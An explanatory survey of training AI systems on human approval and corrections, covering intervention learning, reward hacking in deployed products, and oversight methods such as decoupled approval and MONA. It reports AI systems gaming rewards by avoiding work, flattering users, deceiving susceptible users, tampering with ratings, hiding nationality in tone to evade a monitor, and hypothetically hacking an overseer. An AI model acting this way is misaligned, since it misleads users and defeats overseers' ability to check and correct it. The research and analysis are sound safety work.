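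They couldn't offset this by giving a reward of −1 to the action the person had overridden. The reward calculation depends on the situation an action leads to, which is unknown here because the robot never carried out that action. Instead, they set the *value* of each action directly, at +1 for the person's action and −1 for the overridden one, and add no rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning then spreads these values to other situations. Agents trained this way learned to drive in several simulators, including the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

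*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICoPro, a method that combines corrections with a rough reward that the designer writes in advance. A person reviews short recordings of the agent and may name a better action for one moment in each. Training then requires the corrected action to have a higher value than every alternative by a fixed margin. For example, if the agent values its own action at 5 and the correction at 4, and the margin is 1, the correction must rise to at least 6 if the original stays at 5. The agent then learns from the rough reward while preserving these rankings.

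The argument for ICoPro is that human corrections and the rough reward usually go wrong in different situations, so each can correct the other. In Atari games and simulated highway driving, ICoPro learned from fewer interactions and matched people's preferences better than the methods it was compared with, and the rough reward helped it overcome poor corrections. The argument fails where both signals share a mistake, such as when the reward favors speed and the supervisor also drives too fast.

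### What people do when they take over

Most of these methods assume that a takeover follows a bad action, that the person then acts well, or both. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested these assumptions with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in total. The robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. People took over when the robot had stopped making progress over a longer period.

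This is a problem for RLIF, which puts the largest penalty on the last action before the intervention. Suppose a programmer stops a coding agent at step ten because it has been stuck since a wrong turn at step three. With a discount factor of 0.9, step three gets less than half the penalty that step ten gets (0.9⁷ = 0.48), and each harmless step in between gets a larger penalty than step three.

The assumption that people act well was also wrong. Their corrections were worse than their full demonstrations and often followed a different plan from the robot's. For example, a person might reach for an object from the left when the robot had nearly learned to grasp it from the right. Copying such corrections can make a policy mix two plans that each work on their own.

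The researchers' method, Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. The robot learns from a reward for completing the task, a small bonus for the person's actions and a weak imitation objective. To avoid the problem that Peng's group found, Q-OIL keeps two estimates of value. With a single estimate, a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9 would add 0.45 to the value of the mistake that led to the takeover. Q-OIL calculates future value from the task reward alone, so the bonus raises the value of the correction but not of the mistake before it. The bonus loses its influence as takeovers become rarer.

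Four people then trained simulated robots with six methods on two tasks. Q-OIL did best, HG-DAgger learned something but copied poor corrections, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL completed a bag-packing task in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning but had no bonus never completed it. The studies are small, and Q-OIL needs a task reward, which EIL and the original RLIF don't. The results still give a reason to doubt rankings of methods based on simulated supervisors. The six methods finished in the same order as with real people when the simulated supervisors reacted to stalled progress, but the order matched less well when they reacted to single bad actions.

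## How trained systems exploit human approval

A system trained on approval learns to do whatever wins approval, which may not be what people want. Specialists use the term *reward hacking* for cases where a system earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. Companies that train on their users' reactions acknowledge the problem, but they and their critics disagree about how much harm it does and whether designers can catch it in time.

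### Avoiding a bad rating

Cursor, which made the suggestion model discussed earlier, also trains a coding agent called Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of word pieces from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data stay on-policy or nearly so. In March 2026, Cursor reported that in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

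Training also produced two exploits. The first involved the tool calls Composer uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples could not earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

The policy gradient explains how a discarded action can become more common. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20% of the time. A real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call, which is discarded, in effect earns 0. If Composer attempts the task 95% of the time and makes a broken call 5% of the time, its average reward is 0.95 × −0.6 = −0.57. Because 0 is above this average, training makes broken calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken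 call earns −1, a real attempt is better on average whenever it has any chance of success.

In the second exploit, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could be penalized for a risky edit but not for asking a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward formula, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate fell. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the formula.

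In both cases, Composer could escape a penalty by not doing the work. Cursor's suggestion model can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, but its designers wanted that option because the user hadn't asked for a suggestion. Composer's users have made a request, so its reward has to penalize avoiding the work.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A system can also win approval it doesn't deserve. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

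Adding human ratings to a system's reward can favor flattery even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the designer adds the ratings with weight w, the candid reply earns 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering reply earns more once w exceeds 0.5.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the model because the users had liked it. The company had therefore used approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, and an A/B test that measures approval can't show that users approve of the wrong thing.

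Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in an A/B test preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

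In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help, but only if satisfaction is measured well. Daily return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and they also favoured HH.

### Farewells at Meta

Meta measured the trade-off when it trained its chatbot on predicted "Love" reactions from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of the chatbot, each tested on at least a million user prompts. Meta weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three.

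| Weight on predicted "Love" | "Love" reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "Love" reaction is so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only about 280 extra reactions per million messages. Users often react this way at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get the reaction. The two versions trained for "Love" asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave "Love" the most weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept sending messages.

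The model predicted reactions accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual reaction rates. The reactions were a less reliable measure of what users needed. Meta chose "Love" partly because new users who gave it more often were more likely to still be active in their second week. But that correlation came from chatbots that Meta hadn't trained to attract the reaction, so it doesn't show that producing more reactions makes users more satisfied.

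A user's next message can show what to fix in a reply, such as a wrong date, which a missing heart reaction doesn't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes another method from Meta, in which a model uses the follow-up message to rewrite a reply that the user found unsatisfactory.

### Learning which users to mislead

Averages can hide an exploit that affects only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on feedback from users played by a language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with new conversations.

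Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to steal or take drugs, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. It also agreed with extreme political views.

The researchers then repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

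A model trained on human approval can learn to treat susceptible users differently because its input includes information about the user. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give encouragement +1 and caution −1, while everyone else does the opposite. Cautioning everybody earns an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouraging everybody earns −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and cautioning the rest earns 1. That is only 0.04 more than cautioning everybody, but nothing in the reward penalizes it. With a smaller susceptible group, the model learns the same behavior more slowly.

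A model can learn to target susceptible users from an arbitrary clue. When susceptible users differed from others only in their favourite colour, the model learned to target them faster than when descriptions called them gullible. In another test, half the users were susceptible, but their opening messages gave no sign of it. The model used the rest of the conversation to identify them, though imperfectly. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

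The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began using deception to talk users out of booking. General tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after training, and they never did when only 2% of users were susceptible.

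These experiments show what training can lead to if such users exist, but not how often it happens in real products. The booking tool failed every time, and the advice task was set up so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons.

### Does imitation avoid the problem?

Imitation does prevent some exploits. Nobody approves broken tool calls, so imitating only approved outputs would not have taught Composer to make them. This protection disappears if the designer keeps everything that users didn't reject, because broken calls that nobody judged then stay in the training data.

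Reinforcement and filtered imitation both favour flattery when users approve of it more often than candour. Suppose users approve 90% of flattering replies and 60% of candid ones. If the model learns to match the distribution of approved replies exactly, each round of filtered imitation multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A model that starts out flattering 20% of the time would do so 27% of the time after one round and 94% after ten, because repeated filtering is itself a way of maximising approval.

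Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about reward maximisation with a KL penalty. If a share s of the starting policy's replies have some trait, such as flattery, training changes that share by

s(1 − s) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here r is the reward, β is the strength of optimisation, and m₁, m₀ and Z are the average values of exp(βr) for replies with the trait, replies without it and all replies, respectively. If the reward is log approval and β = 1, exp(βr) is the approval rate, and the formula gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6)/0.66 = 0.07 for the first round of the flattery example.

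Training makes flattery more common if flattering replies score higher than others, and less common if they score lower. The size of the change also depends on s(1 − s), where s is the share of the starting policy's replies that flatter. This is close to zero if the policy almost never flatters, and in this sense imitation stays within what the policy already does. A reward maximiser with the same KL penalty is limited in the same way, and in both cases the limit weakens as training continues.

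Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that writes several replies and picks the highest-scoring one. They then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For roughly 30–40% of these prompts, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the error. Picking the highest-scoring reply made flattery more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So selecting for approval can also make a system more honest, if raters value honesty.

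Meta trained its chatbot with a method close to filtered imitation, so the chatbot provides evidence from a real product. The model generated four replies to each prompt, and Meta trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. If replies with farewells always scored highest, one round would raise their share from 0.72% to 1 − 0.9928⁴ = 2.8%, a second would raise it to 11%, and a fourth to 84%. The actual share was only 2.8% after thousands of training steps, probably because replies with farewells didn't always score highest and the penalty and other rewards limited the increase.

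Williams and colleagues also tried imitation in early experiments, training only on the highest-rated conversations. The results were similar to those with KTO, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

El and Zou (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between the versions in each pair, and El and Zou trained the models to copy the majority's choice. GPT-4o then checked new outputs for problems. The table shows the percentage it flagged before and after training.

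| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.4 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 → 30.0 | 23.0 → 24.5 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.0 | 7.8 → 6.6 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten cases after a single round of training on the preferred texts. Most of the increases were small, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any one figure. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, but the trained model hardly won more sales than the original, so it is doubtful that the readers' approval caused this particular change.

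In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected. Every model with further training did abandon answers in this way, including versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning so far, a form of imitation.

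Imitation can also spread an exploit that a model learned from a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward created for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to score replies with such creatures higher. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI found many examples in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model that never offered the Nerdy personality and used the words even more. The company attributes the spread to reusing its models' outputs as examples to copy. The original reward came from OpenAI rather than from users, but an approved reply can carry a bad habit into training data in the same way.

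### Do real users expose the exploits?

Cursor replies that real users make reward hacking harder to hide. In simulated training, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get work done and notice when they can't. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps the company improve its training.

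Composer's history partly supports them, since Cursor found and repaired both exploits. But users' reactions didn't prevent the second exploit from developing, and staff discovered it because they were tracking how often Composer edited code. Similarly, users in the GPT-4o A/B test liked HH, but public complaints after the release exposed the flattery. OpenAI changed the model's instructions within about two days and then restored the previous version. Real use can thus reveal an exploit quickly if the company monitors something other than the approval it is training on.

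Jackson and colleagues are also right that if a reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. The dispute is over whether approval captures what users want. Approval is more likely to do so in programming, where bad code eventually fails, than in personal conversations, where flattery may never cause a visible failure.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and the study can't show that the distortion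 caused the approval. But the researchers also found that some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me", even though a record of those drafts would show that the users had accepted them.

Complaints are also more likely to get obvious exploits removed than mild ones. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. One of these was the March version, which OpenAI had just restored and kept as the default. An exploit that targets 2% of users would produce even fewer complaints.

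Frequent retraining helps a company repair exploits sooner, but it can also strengthen them before anyone responds. OpenAI took two days to respond to the flattery, enough time for a system on Composer's five-hour schedule to go through nine more rounds of training.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing flattery, but it requires a reliable way to detect such replies, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. (The next section covers MONA and decoupled approval, two methods that change which actions approval can reward.)

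They also suggest that the bias may be strongest when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, because people may favour replies that match their own mistakes. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, it is a particular problem for accept buttons, because the user who made the request nearly always judges the result.

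## Approving single actions as a way to oversee capable systems

Approval may also help people control a system that plans better than they do. In 2014, AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the *approval-directed agent*. This agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A *goal-directed* agent instead takes the action it expects to best achieve its goal, even if people would disapprove.

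In an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitation learners and narrow value learners, and calls all three *act-based agents*. Suppose the user of a chess assistant would castle. An imitation learner castles, because that is the move the user would tell it to play. An approval-directed agent may find a knight move the user overlooked, and play it if it predicts that the user, after studying the move, would rate it higher than castling. A narrow value learner infers what the user wants in the short term, such as keeping a bishop, and plays the move that best achieves that. A goal-directed chess program, by contrast, plays the move most likely to win, even if the user would still call it a blunder after long thought.

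Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. Christiano sees this as both their main drawback and a source of their safety. He thinks users can keep up if other AI systems help them, and that it is acceptable for a person to spend days evaluating a decision the system made in seconds.

Rating an action also requires less knowledge than judging a whole future. Suppose a system must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only needs to judge which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the system knows, and doesn't need to find out where it is.

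The ratings have to reflect the stakes. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead rate the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it adds only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.995 and the agent takes it.

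### Is it a form of imitation?

Wei Dai, a frequent participant in online debates about AI safety, asked the researcher Rohin Shah this question. Shah replied that the two ideas are very similar, since an approval-directed agent in effect imitates an unusual person who deliberates before every action. Another participant pointed out that the agent, unlike an imitator, can take actions that the person would approve of but would never have thought of.

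Dai answered that some methods classed as imitation can do this too. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, infers a reward from a person's behaviour and can then find new ways to earn it. Shah agreed, but added that researchers often infer the reward only to reproduce the person's performance. Whether approval-direction counts as imitation therefore depends on how broadly one uses the word. Approval-direction differs from copying because the person only has to recognise a good action, not produce it.

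Dai thought this freedom made approval-direction riskier. An agent that searches for the highest predicted approval may find an action that scores well because the prediction or the overseer's judgement is wrong. Shah objected that human behaviour has flaws too, which an imitator would copy. Dai replied that people consider a fairly narrow range of actions, within which their judgement is more likely to be sound.

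The more actions an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that fools the overseer. Suppose one action in a million would fool the overseer into giving a top rating. An agent that considers ten random actions has a 0.001% chance of finding one, while an agent that considers a million has a 63% chance.

The same disagreement appears in the comments on Christiano's Arbital essay, where he argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. The researcher Ryan Carey replies that this reasoning works for the kinds of actions people normally take, but that an optimiser may find extreme actions where the prediction fails.

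### Why judging single actions should discourage schemes

The safety argument for approving single actions has four premises:

1. Training strengthens an action only because of that action's own rating, so the agent is a myopic learner.
2. The overseer rates the action by how useful it seems, without waiting to see its results.
3. A harmful long-run scheme needs early steps that pay off only later.
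4. An overseer who doesn't see the scheme, or dislikes it, gives those early steps no extra approval.

If all four hold, training gives the agent no reason to learn the scheme. The overseer doesn't have to detect the scheme, which is a big advantage over waiting for bad behaviour and then correcting the reward.

Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. A reviewer checks that the tests are correct but not how much they cover, so thorough and trivial tests both get a reward of 0.9. The code then gets 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. An agent trained on the total reward learns to write trivial tests, because the total is 1.9 with trivial tests and 1.4 with thorough ones. An agent trained on each step separately gets 0.9 for either kind of test, so it has no incentive to write trivial ones.

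The argument doesn't cover harm done in a single step. One flattering reply can win approval, as the exploits in deployed products showed, and an overseer may approve a complicated code change without understanding it. A designer can divide the work into smaller steps, but the overseer must still be able to judge each one.

Myopic training also does not guarantee a myopic agent. A language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph, and a model trained on ratings of single actions might similarly pursue long-run aims that the ratings never rewarded.

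Another problem is that an action can change its own rating. Suppose an agent can take over its overseer's computer. The real overseer would rate the takeover 0 and doing nothing 1, and a hacked overseer would do the opposite. If the agent thinks its overseer will have been hacked with probability p, the takeover has an expected rating of p and doing nothing has 1 − p. The agent therefore attempts the takeover whenever p is above one half, and expecting to attempt it can push p above one half. Christiano's suggested protections include giving the agent so few actions to choose from that a one-step attack is unlikely to be among them, and asking how the overseer would rate an action if the agent didn't take it.

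### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns this last idea into a training method. In each situation, the policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, which the paper calls the query. Training then makes the query action more or less likely according to its rating.

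Suppose a coding agent is equally likely to fix a bug, which the overseer rates 1, or to tamper with the rating software, which the overseer rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary approval training, the bug fix earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

With decoupled approval, a query about the bug fix gets a rating of 1 if the agent fixed a bug and 11 if it tampered, for an average of 6. A query about tampering gets 0 or 10 in the same two cases, for an average of 5. The bug fix averages 1 point higher than tampering, the same difference as in the overseer's true ratings.

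The general proof uses the policy gradient. If δ(s, k) is the true rating and c is the corruption caused by the action the agent took, the update is

change in θ ∝ [δ(s, k) + c] × ∇ log π(k | s).

Because the policy draws k independently of a, the corruption contributes the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k | s). The second average is zero, for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward has no effect, so the average update is the same as with uncorrupted ratings. Uesato and colleagues also prove that a version that learns a value for each action ends up ranking the actions in the overseer's true order.

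The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to the overseer's rating of every action. Some actions break this assumption because they raise the ratings of similar actions in particular. For example, an email assistant might send its user a message praising such messages. The researchers concede that the assumption is too strong for many real settings.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can corrupt the rating by pushing them. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how well it did at the task.

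| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, value learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, value learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with incorruptible rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

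Most of the improvement came from approving single actions, and decoupling removed much of the tampering that remained. Agents trained on ordinary approval collected apples until they came across the blocks. They then tampered with the blocks and went back to collecting apples. They didn't seek out chances to tamper, as expected from the argument about myopic learners. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

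However, the approval in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A person would find giving approval harder, because to judge an action the agent didn't take, they would have to imagine what would have followed. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

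Decoupling protects the rating of a single action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address schemes that take several steps. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent ignores rewards from later steps, so all the foresight that training rewards comes from the overseer.

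The paper makes the safety argument precise with a causal diagram. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if its action can affect its reward through that thing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later situation and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action, but not by preparing to mislead them later.

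Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code to pass them, as in the earlier example. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model received less reward in training but wrote better code.

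In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same teacher's finances favourably when she was listed as Welsh and more sceptically when she was listed as English. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

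The monitor seems to have had little effect. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality in its summaries. They think the model already tended not to mention it before training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task at all, but it still performed well at some horizons without cheating.

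### How the overseer forms the approval

MONA's protection depends on approving an action without using its results. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the loan model make the decision and used the copy's success as the approval for the summary. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

In the safest version, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and ask whether the action would help. This restricts the agent to plans they could complete themselves. The researchers expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next. Asking better-informed predictors allows more ambitious plans, but traders in a prediction market, for example, might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score and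 recommend the summary without telling the overseer why. If overseers wait for the real outcome and score each action by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Many everyday approvals fall between these versions. A programmer who accepts a code change after watching it run is partly judging its outcome, so their approval would protect less against schemes than approval given before the code runs.

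### What MONA costs

An agent that needs approval for each step can't learn a brilliant plan that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so MONA would have been unlikely to find it.

A MONA agent can still do better than the expert who supervises it. The paper proves that if the approval for each action equals the total reward the expert would get by taking over afterwards, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert in every situation. For example, if the expert picks a move worth 5 half the time and a move worth 10 the other half, a perfect imitator gets 7.5 on average, but the MONA agent always picks the better move and gets 10. These results are about measured reward, so they show improvement only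 if the reward and the approval are accurate.

A designer can let the agent plan a few steps ahead to recover some performance, but the effect on safety is hard to predict. In one decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looked one step ahead earned 91 points, while one that looked two steps ahead earned −91. An agent with a short horizon can also take the first part of a scheme because that part happens to look good, then exploit it. In 2025 the researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They expect MONA to become useful when systems can hide bad behaviour from monitors.

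In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined whether MONA still works when a trained model replaces the perfect overseer. In the data released with the original paper, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then trained two models, one to predict how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

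The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely achieves anything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The low success rate is also weak evidence against learned approval, because this agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original trained for about a million steps. Heath attributes the failures to too little training.

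### The case for pure imitation

Other researchers think it is safer not to maximise approval at all. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow extinction if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and better training makes the imitation more accurate.

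Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which are that some part of the imitator would develop its own goals. One is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a planner, which might plan to take over. They reply that the imitator needs to reproduce only the limited planning that people do. Even if it computed a dangerous plan internally, nothing would carry it out unless the system also output the actions.

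Another objection is that a hidden planner might imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goals once in use. The reply is that such a planner would add nothing to accuracy, because during training it would only pass along the correct imitation. Training should therefore gradually remove it or put its capacity to better use. Cohen and Hutter admit that this isn't a "knockdown argument" and that some model designs complicate it.

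Their case is strongest for systems that copy what people do. It applies much less well to filtered imitation. Repeated filtering also maximises approval, and the approved outputs may be things no person would have written. The argument is also about extinction and doesn't rule out everyday harm, because people flatter and deceive one another and an accurate imitator would too. Christiano preferred approval to imitation on practical grounds, because imitating a person effectively may be harder for some tasks than solving them a completely different way.

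### Byrnes's reassessment

Christiano hoped to build approval-directed agents by having people and AI assistants jointly supervise increasingly capable systems. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has long doubted that this method would work, but in 2026 he argued that the idea of an approval-directed agent is still worth keeping.

He starts from a distinction drawn by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that wants its overseer's future approval has a reason to manipulate the overseer. That reason disappears if the agent instead judges each plan by what the overseer would think of it now, because the overseer would reject a plan to manipulate them. But no person could inspect every plan an advanced system considers, so the system would need a learned model of the overseer. That model could be wrong, and it would be limited to what the overseer knows, so the system couldn't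 use it to judge a plan for an experiment in a field the overseer had never heard of.

Byrnes thinks human pride works in a similar way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he wouldn't want to win it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. Even if the trick might succeed, just thinking about it makes Alex imagine Hugh's disgust. Byrnes suggests that the brain has an inborn reward for imagined approval, and that a designer might build something like it into an AI system. He says he has no plan for doing so.

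One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that Alex may be honest because Hugh would turn against him if he discovered any dishonesty. In a reply to another reader that also applies here, Byrnes pointed out that some people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. His argument only needs some people to do this sometimes, because that shows a brain can work this way.

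That other reader had asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good, since an imagined overseer never checks the results. The reader also suggested that people like Alex may be safe partly because their intelligence is limited, a limit that someone copying the design could remove.

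## How to design interfaces that collect approval

The methods described so far differ in how they learn from a user's click, but what a click can mean depends partly on which buttons the designer provides. If an email program offers only "send" and "delete", a user who finds a draft passable and one who finds it perfect will both press "send", and no training method can distinguish the two clicks afterwards.

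### What each control records

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) sorts systems by the part of the learner that human feedback changes, such as its reward, its policy or the way it explores. Approval and disapproval changed the reward in some of the surveyed systems and the policy in others, so a designer has to choose the interface control and the learning method together.

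| Control | What it records | What it leaves unclear | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether this draft passed | How good it was, what was wrong with it, whether the user read it | Reward learning, or filtered imitation if "accepted" means "right" |
| Accept with edit | The draft and the version the user sent | Whether the change fixed a fact or a matter of taste, and what the user left unfixed | Preference pairs, or imitation if users edit thoroughly |
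| Choose among options | Which option the user liked best | Whether any of them was good | Preference learning |
| Take over | When the user stepped in and what they did next | Which earlier step caused the trouble, and whether the user's own actions are worth copying | Learning to avoid takeovers, or exploring what the user tried |
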